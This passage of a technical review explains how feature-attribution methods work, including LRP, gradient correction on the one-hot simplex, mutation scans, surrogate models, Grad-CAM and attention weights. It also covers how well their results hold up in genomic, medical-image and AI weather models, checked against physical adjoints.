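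Constants in the network also receive relevance. In the two-switch network f = 1 − h, the unit h is 0 at the input, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and both switches score 0. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, apart from numerical safeguards, the original LRP rules are equivalent to Input×Gradient up to a scaling factor. Basic LRP therefore also fails to credit redundant inputs.

Transformers need further rules. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons that gradients give unreliable contributions in these models. LayerNorm rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. Doubling the whole list barely changes the result, so the Input×Gradient scores across this step add up to roughly zero, however much information passes through. Ali and colleagues instead pass relevance through the normalisation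 step unchanged.

An attention head computes a product AV, where V holds content from each position and A holds the weights for combining it. The weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Ali and colleagues treat A as fixed and send all the relevance through V, so their scores cover the content that the head moved but leave out the reasons it weighted one position above another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between A and V, which is also its Shapley value for a reference of zero. They then carry A's half back through the softmax with

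Rᵢ = uᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

where uᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ′ the relevance arriving at that weight.

Achtibat and colleagues report that their method gives more faithful scores than earlier methods on an image model and two language models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with about as much computation as one backward pass. None of these models takes DNA or protein sequences as input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that existing rules for transformers also ignore the positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and so fail to preserve the total. This could matter for DNA, where the spacing between two binding sites can affect how they work together.

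Early implementations also applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). If a paper reports only that it used LRP on a transformer, readers don't have enough information to reproduce its scores.

### Gradients that point off the simplex

Every gradient method described so far has a problem with one-hot inputs that has nothing to do with the choice of formula. At any position, the four numbers (a, c, g, t) of a real sequence satisfy

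a + c + g + t = 1.

The four coordinates a, c, g and t at a position are non-negative and sum to 1, so the allowed points form a simplex, a solid tetrahedron with one base at each corner. Adding λ(a + c + g + t − 1) to the output of any trained model f, where λ is any constant, gives a new model with the same predictions, because the term in brackets is zero for every real sequence. We therefore can't distinguish the two models using training or test data, even though all four derivatives at that position are larger by λ in the new model.

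Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified this as a source of noise in attribution maps. The data do not determine λ, so its value depends on incidental details of training. For instance, Majdandzic et al. found that starting from larger random weights makes the problem worse.

Their correction removes the part of the gradient that points straight off the simplex. The direction at right angles to it is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 1. If μ is the mean of the four derivatives in G, then G · n = 4μ/2 = 2μ, and the unwanted part is (G · n)n = (μ, μ, μ, μ). Subtracting it gives

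Gₖ(corrected) = Gₖ − μ.

The gradient (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mean of 0.2, so the corrected gradient is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). If the sequence has A at this position, its Input×Gradient score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If it has C, the score falls from 0.1 to −0.1. The negative score makes sense, since changing C to A should raise the output. The correction doesn't change the differences between bases, which are still 0.4 or 0, so someone who only uses Gᵢₖ − Gᵢₚ to estimate the effects of mutations does not need it.

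The original gradient in this example makes an angle of about 49° with the simplex. Such angles are fairly common. In the maps that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the angle exceeded 30° at 20 to 40 per cent of positions, 45° at 10 to 20 per cent and 60° at 5 to 15 per cent.

To measure the correction's benefit, they made 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases with known motifs at known positions. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on these sequences, each 50 times from different random initial weights. They compared the maps with the true motif positions using cosine similarity and two measures of how well the scores separate motif bases from the rest. On these measures, the correction consistently and substantially improved plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and two other averaged-gradient methods.

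The true answer is unknown for real DNA, so the researchers used the average map of 50 networks instead. The correction again helped more at positions with larger angles. It also produced cleaner motifs for networks that predict enhancer activity and DNA accessibility, and it rarely made a map worse. The example maps are less persuasive than the tests on artificial data, because the researchers chose sequences with large angles and visibly good results. All of the networks were convolutional and far smaller than Evo 2. The algebra holds for any one-hot input, but it is unknown how much the correction would help with a large language model.

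Integrated Gradients can avoid the problem with a suitable reference. If the reference holds background base frequencies such as (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), the whole path stays on the simplex. Any amount μ shared by the four derivatives then contributes μ Σₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ) = μ(1 − 1) = 0 to the position's total. With an all-zero reference, the contribution is μ, so the noise remains. The all-zero reference also lies off the simplex, where the model's output has no clear meaning.

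Subtracting the mean takes one line of code, and Majdandzic and colleagues reasonably recommend always doing it, but it doesn't remove other kinds of noise. Real sequences lie only at the corners of the simplex, so even a corrected gradient describes the slope towards mixtures of bases that no genome contains. Nagai and colleagues add that a model can predict held-out data well even when its output varies so unevenly between neighbouring sequences that its gradients are unstable.

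### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis, the direct alternative to a gradient, records

Mᵢₖ = f(x with letter k at position i) − f(x)

for every position and every other letter. This takes 3L + 1 runs for DNA and 19L + 1 for a protein, or 601 runs for 200 bases and 5,701 for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each input is a proper sequence, so the scores need no simplex correction. Recording the change in every output of a protein language model, instead of in one target, gives what researchers call the categorical Jacobian.

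A mutation scan can detect effects that a gradient misses. Suppose a unit counts matches to a six-base motif and outputs max(0, matches − 5.5). For a sequence with five matches, the output is 0 and the gradient is 0 at every position, because matches − 5.5 is negative. Changing the one mismatched base completes the motif and raises the output to 0.5. A scan finds this mutation, which matters when assessing whether a variant could create a new binding site.

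In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran a mutation scan on a small convolutional network that recognises where cells start translating a gene into protein. They made 717,000 single mutants from 1,195 correctly classified human sequences, and 18,682 of these changed the network's prediction from positive to negative. Mutations to the bases around the start codon stood out, especially at positions −3 and +4, which laboratory work had already shown to be the most influential. So did mutations that created a premature stop codon, which would cut the protein short.

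They then computed attribution maps for the 18,682 mutants and checked whether the highest-scoring base lay in the mutated codon. For mutations near the start codon, any base in the surrounding consensus sequence counted as a hit. The table gives the percentage of hits for four of the seven methods. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations.

| Method | All mutations | Around the start codon | New stop codon | Other downstream mutations |
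|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 45.1 | 46.7 | 97.9 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.3 | 46.0 | 96.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9 | 32.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 2.5 |

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that LRP is the most accurate method, but its lead over Integrated Gradients is less than one percentage point on a single network. In the last column, all four methods do little better than chance, since a base picked at random from 203 would fall in the right codon about 1.5 per cent of the time. A map that highlights another part of the sequence may still be correct, because a mutation can tip a borderline prediction without being the largest contributor to it.

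The main weakness of mutation scans is that they miss redundant elements, so both of the gene's switches score 0. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, 2025) attribute low perturbation scores to redundant neurons. That explanation fits experiments that silence neurons better than it fits mutation scans, because a mutated base changes for every neuron that receives it as input. Redundancy in the sequence itself is the more likely cause of low scores in mutation scans.

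Testing every pair of mutations would reveal two redundant bases, but a sequence of L bases has 9L(L − 1)/2 double mutants, or 179,100 for only 200 bases. The test would also fail if the sequence had a third copy of the site. Disrupting whole sites together is more practical. In *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) scrambled every combination of one, two or three binding sites for the protein AP-1 in one sequence, 100 times each. The predicted DNA accessibility fell rapidly towards the level of shuffled DNA as they scrambled more sites.

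Nagai and colleagues explain that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, while inserting it into random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. Each of two redundant sites is sufficient but not necessary. The insertion test requires many random sequences, so that the effects of motifs occurring in them by chance average out.

### Fitting a simple model to many mutants

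A single-mutation scan only explores sequences one step away from the original. Surrogate methods sample a wider neighbourhood and fit a simple model, whose parameters people can read, to the large model's predictions there. Seitz and colleagues developed one for DNA called SQUID, which works in three steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, mutating each base with a probability of 10 per cent, and run the large model on all of them.
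2. Fit φ = Σᵢₖ θᵢₖxᵢₖ and ŷ = g(φ), where ŷ is the predicted output and g is a curve that can level off at the top and bottom. A noise term allows the scatter around the curve to vary.
3. Read the numbers θᵢₖ as the attribution map.

This method can detect redundant sites. At a mutation rate of 10 per cent, a seven-base site survives intact in 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of the copies. In about 27 per cent of copies, two such sites each carry at least one mutation, so the fit includes many sequences that show the effect of losing both sites.

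The curve g matters because the effects of mutations do not add up linearly. In a network that predicts DNA accessibility, Seitz and colleagues found that almost any two mutations in the seven-base core of an AP-1 site brought the prediction close to background, so further mutations could reduce it only slightly. For one representative sequence, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's was 0.86 with the curve and 0.58 with a linear surrogate.

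Seitz and colleagues' main test compared maps of the same motif at 50 places in the genome. SQUID's maps varied less around their average than maps from mutation scans or plain gradients. This held for most of the proteins they tried, across three convolutional networks. But consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy. A method that drew an identical motif at every site would score perfectly, and some of the variation is real because neighbouring proteins affect binding. They also report that SQUID improved predictions of the effects of single-base variants, which is better evidence because a method can't score well on that test just by producing uniform maps.

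Surrogates can also answer narrower questions. *PoolParty*, which describes software for designing sets of DNA sequences, includes a study of SpliceAI, a network that predicts how cells cut and join RNA. The researchers inserted competing splice sites of different strengths at different distances from a normal site in the gene *SMN2*. They used a surrogate to study how the competitor affected predicted use of the normal site. The researcher must know which features to vary for this kind of design, but not for SQUID's random mutations. Both approaches require many runs of the large model, and Nagai and colleagues note that this computation limits surrogates to a few chosen regions.

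### Interpreting larger models

Developers of larger biological models mostly use the same methods. Wang, Zuo and colleagues list gradients as an interpretation strategy for GET, a transformer for gene regulation, and perturbations plus attention for Geneformer, a single-cell model. They list all three for Enformer, which predicts gene expression from long stretches of DNA.

Methods for longer inputs tend to perturb larger units. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) presents CREME, a toolkit that perturbs whole regulatory elements instead of single bases. Applied to Enformer, it identified elements that raise or lower predicted expression and described how they interact. This approach suits a model that uses distant regulatory DNA, because a map of individual bases would take a lot of computation and be hard to read.

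The start-codon test of Evo 2 described earlier used single-base changes, and the model's response matched the genetic code. AlphaGenome's score for the real variant near *SORT1* agreed less well with experiment. Laboratory work had established the causal gene, but the model predicted larger effects on two of its neighbours. A mutation scan reports exactly what the model predicts for each mutant, so the error in such a case comes from the prediction rather than the scan.

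Hunklinger and Ferruz describe gradient scores for protein language models that predict disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, or how tightly antibodies bind. In both cases, researchers compared the amino acids' scores with established biophysical rules, such as predictions of which parts of a protein attract water. They found strong agreement and concluded that the models had identified the relevant features. The agreement makes the scores believable, but it is weaker evidence than a mutation experiment. Amino acids that attract water are common in disordered regions, so the scores could match the rule without showing accurately which of these amino acids the model used.

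## Gradients on images and weather fields

Pixel brightness and air temperature, unlike a DNA base, can change by tiny amounts, so a derivative with respect to them describes a change that could really happen. Gradients on images and weather fields have other weaknesses, mostly because neighbouring values are closely related. Weather forecasters have computed the same kind of gradient from physical models for decades, so unlike biologists, they can check a learned model's sensitivities against an independent set.

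### Vision transformers and the patch grid

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a token. A common version splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. As with the spectral bands earlier, the gradient at the pixels of patch p is Wᵀgₚ, where W is the first layer's weight matrix and gₚ is the gradient at the patch's token.

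Each row of W is a pattern of 16 × 16 pixels. The gradient inside each patch is a weighted sum of these same patterns, and the weights gₚ can change abruptly from one patch to the next. The map therefore often has a repeating texture, with visible edges where patches meet. In a convolutional network with overlapping windows, each pixel feeds several neighbouring units, which tends to blur these edges.

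The grid is a real feature of the model's derivative, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the tissue or landscape pictured. A researcher can expose it by shifting the image half a patch sideways, computing a new map and shifting the map back. The patch edges will have moved, while the edge of a tumour should be where it was. Averaging the maps over several shifts softens the grid, but each shift requires a forward and a backward pass.

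Grad-CAM avoids pixels altogether and scores the patches at a layer deep inside the network. If Aₚₖ is the value of feature k at patch p and there are P patches, it computes

αₖ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₚₖ and sₚ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₚₖ).

Grad-CAM averages each feature's effect on the output across the image (αₖ), then gives high scores to patches where the features that raise the output are strong. It sets negative scores to zero, which hides any evidence against the class. A feature that raises the output in one half of the image and lowers it equally in the other also drops out of the map, because its αₖ is zero.

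The result is only 196 numbers, which software interpolates to the size of the image. The smooth outlines in a published heatmap come from this interpolation. A lesion eight pixels wide cannot be located more precisely than its patch.

Many vision transformers make their prediction from a single summary token. The prediction doesn't depend on the patch tokens output by the last layer, so their gradients are exactly zero and Grad-CAM gives a blank map. The researcher has to choose an earlier layer, such as the input to the last attention block. Even there, attention has already mixed information between patches, so a high score for a token doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from the pixels at its position.

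### Whole-slide pathology

Digital pathology adds a level above the patch. A scanned slide can measure 100,000 × 100,000 pixels, which is too many to pass through a large model at once. Software therefore cuts the slide into tiles, about 150,000 of them at 256 × 256 pixels if it keeps the blank ones. A pretrained encoder with frozen weights converts each tile xₜ into an embedding hₜ = E(xₜ). A much smaller network, the aggregator, then predicts the diagnosis from all the embeddings. By the chain rule,

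∂f/∂xₜ = Jₜᵀwₜ, where wₜ = ∂f/∂hₜ

and Jₜ holds the encoder's derivatives for that tile.

This splits the explanation in two. Which tiles matter depends on the aggregator, and a researcher can work that out from saved embeddings with little compute. Which cells matter within a tile also depends on the encoder, so the researcher has to reload the tile and run the encoder forwards and backwards, with wₜ · E(xₜ) as the target output and wₜ held fixed. The split is exact for plain gradients but only approximate for Integrated Gradients over the whole slide, because wₜ changes along the path as the other tiles change.

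A tile's contribution can be estimated as (hₜ − h′) · wₜ, where h′ is the embedding of a tile of blank glass. Many aggregators accept any number of tiles, so it is also easy to leave one out, though the output will change little if hundreds of others show the same tumour. Pathologists more often see heatmaps of the aggregator's attention weights, which the next section covers. With any of these scores, a tile may rank highly because of its tumour cells or its stain colour, and only the step through the encoder can help distinguish the two.

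### A benchmark on medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on ten sets of medical images and on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, using up to 5,000 images from each. The models are the convolutional network ResNet-50 and two kinds of vision transformer. The study ranks the methods on six measures. One is the area under the insertion curve, which is larger if the model's output recovers quickly as pixels are restored in order of their scores. The table gives the average rank of five methods on ResNet-50, where 1 is the best and 11 the worst. In this study, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 25 noisy copies of the image.

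| Method | Photographs | Blood cells | Retinal scans (OCT) | Abdominal organs (OrganA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 9.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.8 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 5.0 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

No method does well on every dataset. With the same network design, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods on photographs (0.630) and the worst on blood cells (0.099). A method's performance on photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on medical images.

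The ranks are only rough. Two of the six measures match each other for every method on ImageNet, so the average counts one result twice. On the tissue and retina datasets, ResNet-50 put nearly every image in the same class, and those two measures stayed at 0.500 for every method tested, which makes the methods hard to rank there.

The benchmark also shows that a method may not work as intended on a different architecture. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. On ImageNet with a standard vision transformer, its insertion and deletion scores match the plain gradient's to three decimal places (0.257 and 0.163). Such transformers normally use a different activation function, so there are no ReLUs to change and the method returns the plain gradient.

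### Saliency maps as adjoint sensitivities

A weather model F turns the current state of the atmosphere, x₀, into a later state, xₜ = F(x₀). A small initial change δx₀ leads to the change δxₜ = Mδx₀, where the matrix M holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Meteorologists call this the tangent-linear model. If J(xₜ) is a single number, such as the average wind speed over a city, its gradient with respect to the initial state is

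∂J/∂x₀ = Mᵀ ∂J/∂xₜ.

The adjoint model is the code that multiplies by Mᵀ. Backpropagation performs the same multiplication in a neural network, so a saliency map for a forecast is an adjoint sensitivity. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, describes sensitivity analysis as the main use of adjoints, from which all others derive.

A tangent-linear run shows how one initial change affects every output, while an adjoint run shows how every initial value affects one output. The AI weather model SFNO takes 73 variables on a quarter-degree grid as input, or about 76 million numbers. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of a chosen output to all of them.

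Writing an adjoint for a physical model takes a lot of work, particularly for clouds and rain, so few physical models have one. Hakim (2026) points out in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events* that adjoints for AI models are now available everywhere. Physical adjoints are still valuable as an independent check because they come from the equations of motion instead of from training.

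### Three variables with known equations

The check is cleanest when the equations are known exactly. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Its state circles around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Near the crossing between them, a small change in the state can send it to the other lobe. The researchers trained a network with about 13,000 weights to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in held-out data. They also calculated the true matrix M directly from the equations.

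They then built a physical reference for each family of methods by putting the true derivatives into that family's formula. Here Mⱼᵢ is the derivative of output j with respect to input i, and x′ is the system's mean state.

| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | plain gradient | Mⱼᵢ |
| Contribution, reference built into the method | Input×Gradient, three LRP rules | xᵢMⱼᵢ |
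| Contribution, reference chosen by the user | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of Mⱼᵢ along the path from x′ |

At 500 points, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. These ranges exclude an LRP rule that discards negative contributions, because it agreed less well with the rest of its family. Comparing signs alone was a weaker test, because agreement was 90 to 100 per cent with matching references and still 65 to 76 per cent with mismatched ones. When signs were included, plain gradients and the methods with a built-in reference were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), although each family was close to its own correct answer.

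Higgs and colleagues also found that the scores tended to agree less with the physical references where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly inside a lobe, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still predict well. Near the crossing, the forecasts were worse but the sensitivities were more accurate.

The pattern is only a tendency, since the correlation between forecast error and the measure of local instability was 0.23. Some of it may come from measuring agreement by the angle between the network's scores and the reference. Where one derivative is much larger than the others, getting that one right is enough for a small angle. Even so, a network that explains 99.99 per cent of the variance can have inaccurate derivatives in some places, so a good fit is not enough to infer that the derivatives are accurate.

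### Four networks and a matched adjoint

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, repeated this kind of test on a simulated two-dimensional layer of fluid, heated from below and cooled from above, on a grid of 128 × 64 points. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. The target output was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead, and the reference was the adjoint of the simulator that had produced the training data. The physics, variables and grid were the same, so any disagreement had to come from the networks.

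| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of the sensitivities | Cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | nearly 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | nearly 2 | about 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps. But three of them produced sensitivity maps with relative errors above 1, which is worse than a map of all zeros. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, yet its sensitivities were no better than those of the worst forecaster. The adjoint sensitivity formed a continuous band along the path of the warm fluid that would later enter the region, while the Swin Transformer's broke up into patches of both signs.

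Chen and colleagues then applied changes of realistic size to the initial states. Each network responded much as its gradient predicted but differently from the simulated fluid, so the error lay in the networks rather than the gradients. The networks had been trained to predict states accurately, which constrains their derivatives only indirectly. The researchers suggest that some networks did better because of their architecture, but they have not tested the effect of architecture separately from that of size or training.

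There is no trusted adjoint for El Niño forecasts, so Chen and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They studied CTEFNet, a network that predicts Pacific sea temperatures from the previous 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields, and averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events. The main patterns persisted when any single event was removed, predicted the network's response to larger changes, and matched known precursors such as westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. Only the third check goes beyond the network to the ocean, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it shows consistency with established dynamics and is not a direct validation.

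### Cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared SFNO's sensitivities for cyclone Xynthia, which hit Europe in 2010, with those from an earlier study that used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model. They ran SFNO for six steps of six hours and took the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay as the target output.

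The two sets of maps were very similar. In both, the main influence on the storm's growth was a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from near the Azores towards Portugal. The temperature and wind maps also had nearly the same shapes, although SFNO's were coarser and had lower peaks. SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, which has no known physical explanation. SFNO depended heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces and is not one of COAMPS's basic variables.

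The researchers next used the gradient to change the initial state, by at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature. Kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the change lowered it by about as much. The same change made 20° farther west had almost no effect. This confirms that SFNO responds to changes in the places its gradient highlights. The evidence that the atmosphere does too comes from the comparison with COAMPS.

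Baño-Medina and colleagues call that comparison "purely qualitative", since the two models differ in their starting data, variables and grids. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of 0.7 or higher between AI and physical adjoints across more than 100 cases, for forecasts of around 48 hours. A correlation of 0.7 means one map accounts for about half of the variance in the other. Forecasters can reasonably use such a map to choose a region to observe, but should be more careful with its details.

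### Exact gradients with implausible physics

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got less encouraging results. They tested Google's GraphCast, which is a graph neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the equations of motion with learned components for processes such as clouds. First they checked GraphCast's derivatives. For any vectors δx and λ, a correct adjoint must satisfy

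(Mδx) · λ = δx · (Mᵀλ),

and the two sides agreed to 15 digits. This shows that the code computes the transpose correctly, but it would be equally true of a model with absurd physics.

They then compared the sensitivities with those of MPAS-A, a physical model, for a single point in the jet stream six hours ahead. Conditions there depend on the air upstream, and MPAS-A's sensitivities lay upstream as expected. GraphCast's sensitivity to temperature was confined to the target point itself. Its sensitivity to wind resembled MPAS-A's but was noisier, and its sensitivity to humidity was ten times as strong. NeuralGCM's sensitivities formed sensible upstream patterns but had noise at several heights, which the researchers attribute to the model's learned components.

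GraphCast's design is a likely cause of the sensitivity at the target point. The model predicts a change g(x) and adds it to the current state, so M is the identity matrix plus the derivative of g. Unless the derivative of g cancels the identity, any disturbance leaves a copy of itself where it started. Training does little to produce this cancellation, because real weather never contains a disturbance confined to one grid point. The DNA gradients that point off the simplex have a similar cause. In both cases, the data do not determine the derivative in directions in which the data never vary.

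MPAS-A is also an imperfect reference. Its adjoint covers large-scale air motion but omits clouds, convection and radiation, so part of the difference in humidity may come from that missing physics. Baño-Medina and colleagues may have found better agreement partly because they averaged the target output over a whole region, which allows noise to cancel, whereas Tian and colleagues used a single point.

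### Correcting the initial state

If the target output is the forecast error L, its gradient shows how to change the initial state to make the forecast better. Repeating the step

x₀ ← x₀ − η ∂L/∂x₀,

with a small step size η, leads to an initial state from which the model makes a much more accurate forecast. Vonich and Hakim did this with GraphCast in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), starting from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. According to Higgs and colleagues, their corrections reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 86 per cent.

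This proves that much better initial states for GraphCast exist and can be found using its gradients. No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because computing L requires knowing the weather ten days later. It is also uncertain how much closer the corrected states are to the real atmosphere, because the procedure adjusts a very large number of values to fit a known outcome and can compensate for GraphCast's own errors as easily as for errors in ERA5. Running the corrected state in a different weather model helps to distinguish the two kinds of correction, since one that only offsets GraphCast's errors should improve the other model's forecast much less.

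The size of the improvement is not evidence of realistic physics either, because gradient descent needs correct derivatives of GraphCast, and Tian and colleagues showed that correct derivatives can still give implausible sensitivities. How a correction develops is more informative. Doyle and Lloveras computed corrections to a five-day GraphCast forecast of Storm Pedro, which struck western Europe in February 2026. The corrections grew rapidly and travelled along the jet stream like Rossby waves, the large meanders that carry disturbances downstream in the real atmosphere.

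### Tracing a forecast to its observations

Most AI weather models learn from reconstructions such as ERA5. GraphDOP, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from observations such as satellite measurements, so its gradients show which measurements a forecast depends on. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examined a version with about 58 million weights.

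After 1,500 training steps, GraphDOP's 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the Southern Ocean, was only slightly sensitive to the satellite channel studied. After 50,000 steps, the sensitivity showed a clear pattern west of the island, where its weather comes from. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the most influential measurements lay just west of Ireland for the 24-hour forecast and further west for the 48- and 72-hour forecasts. Some of this locality is built in, because GraphDOP's attention window limits how far information can travel. Many distant measurements therefore have a sensitivity of exactly zero, whatever the model has learned.

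Forecasters also have a method for measuring contributions, called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact. Let x_b be the estimate of the atmosphere before new observations arrive, x_a the estimate afterwards, and e(x) the squared error of a forecast that starts from x. Then

e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b) · ½[∇e(x_a) + ∇e(x_b)].

This is Integrated Gradients with x_b as the reference, except that it averages the gradient at the two ends of the path instead of at many points along it. A negative share means the observation reduced the error. Laloyaux and colleagues applied the method to GraphDOP and concluded that the model combines information from satellites and conventional instruments. Higgs and colleagues describe the resulting ranking of observation types as sensible.

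### Gradients through repeated steps

AI weather models usually make long forecasts by feeding each output back in as the next input. Over K steps, the matrix of derivatives is the product

M = M_K ⋯ M₂M₁,

so errors in the derivatives multiply. A model that overstated the growth of a disturbance by 10 per cent per step would overstate its sensitivity 1.8 times after the six steps of the Xynthia forecast, and about ten times after 24 steps.

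Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that AI sensitivities may remain useful beyond five days because, unlike conventional adjoints, they do not rely on a linearised model. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's sensitivities valid for ten days or more. Backpropagation differentiates the full model without simplifying its physics, but the resulting derivative still describes only the effect of small changes. In a chaotic system, the changes must be smaller for longer forecasts if the derivative is to remain accurate. Before relying on a ten-day sensitivity map, a researcher should therefore apply a change of realistic size and check whether the forecast responds as predicted.

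In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) computed gradients through up to 24 steps of 12 hours each in ConvCastNet, a convolutional network on a coarse 3° grid. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, the forecast error up to day 8 was sensitive mainly to initial winds over the Caribbean. By days 10 and 12, the sensitive area had spread upstream as far as the Pacific and Asia, which is physically reasonable. But after about ten days, ConvCastNet's forecasts of the main pressure pattern are on average no better than the long-term average, so the 12-day sensitivity map explains the errors of a forecast with little skill.

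Perkan and colleagues also replaced the model's predictions for the tropics with the actual weather as each forecast ran. This barely improved forecasts for the middle latitudes, even though the gradients showed that errors at 40 to 50°N were sensitive to humidity near the equator. These results are compatible because the benefit of correcting a region depends on how wrong the forecast is there, as well as on how sensitive errors elsewhere are to it. The researchers also suggest that stronger influences from nearer regions outweigh the tropical one.

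The gradients also depend on the error measure. Perkan and colleagues used the absolute error |r|, whose derivative is 1 or −1 however small the error r is, so grid points with negligible errors count as much as those with large ones. They suggest that the squared error, with derivative 2r, may work better, and recommend smooth activation functions instead of ReLU variants.

### Generative samplers

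A diffusion model generates a state of the atmosphere by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, computed gradients for one called cBottle, which generates weather for a given date and map of sea surface temperatures. The temperatures c influence every step, so their effects have to be added up. If step k produces the state Xₖ = Gₖ(Xₖ₋₁, c), the sensitivity of a quantity q of the final state is

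∂q/∂c = Σₖ (∂q/∂Xₖ)(∂Gₖ/∂c).

Dobra and colleagues treat the steps as a continuous process and solve the corresponding equation, which avoids storing the whole calculation. The starting noise must stay fixed, because otherwise a random difference between two samples would look like an effect of the sea. Each gradient then describes one possible day's weather, and estimating the average response takes many samples with different noise.

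They used 2,536 samples to estimate how sea temperatures affect the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. The gradients predicted the changes in cBottle's own output fairly well, with a typical error of 0.47 W/m². In most oceans, the sensitivities were about the same size as those from physical climate models, but in the Pacific they were 10 to 100 times larger.

Dobra and colleagues suspect that the date is partly responsible. Sea temperatures follow the seasons, so cBottle can learn the same seasonal effect from either the date or the temperatures, and a gradient for temperature alone gives only part of the response. They also found tile-shaped artefacts when they computed gradients for long-term average sea temperatures. Those averages are smoother than the temperatures on any real day.

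## Reading attention weights

A transformer computes its attention weights whenever it makes a prediction, so reading them takes little extra computation, whereas gradients need a backward pass and mutation scans need many forward passes. The weights are also positive and sum to 1, so a heatmap of them looks like a division of credit. These properties make attention heatmaps appealing, but each weight describes only one intermediate step in the calculation.

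### What a weight leaves out

At each layer, a transformer holds one vector per position. An attention head converts the vector at every position j into a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then computes

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√d) and oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and oᵢ is the head's output at position i.

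Suppose the scaled query-key products for two positions are 2 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also that, at full weight, the first position's value would raise the target logit by 0.1 and the second's by 3. Their contributions are then 0.09 and 0.36, so the second position contributes about four times as much as the first, although its attention weight is only about a seventh as large.

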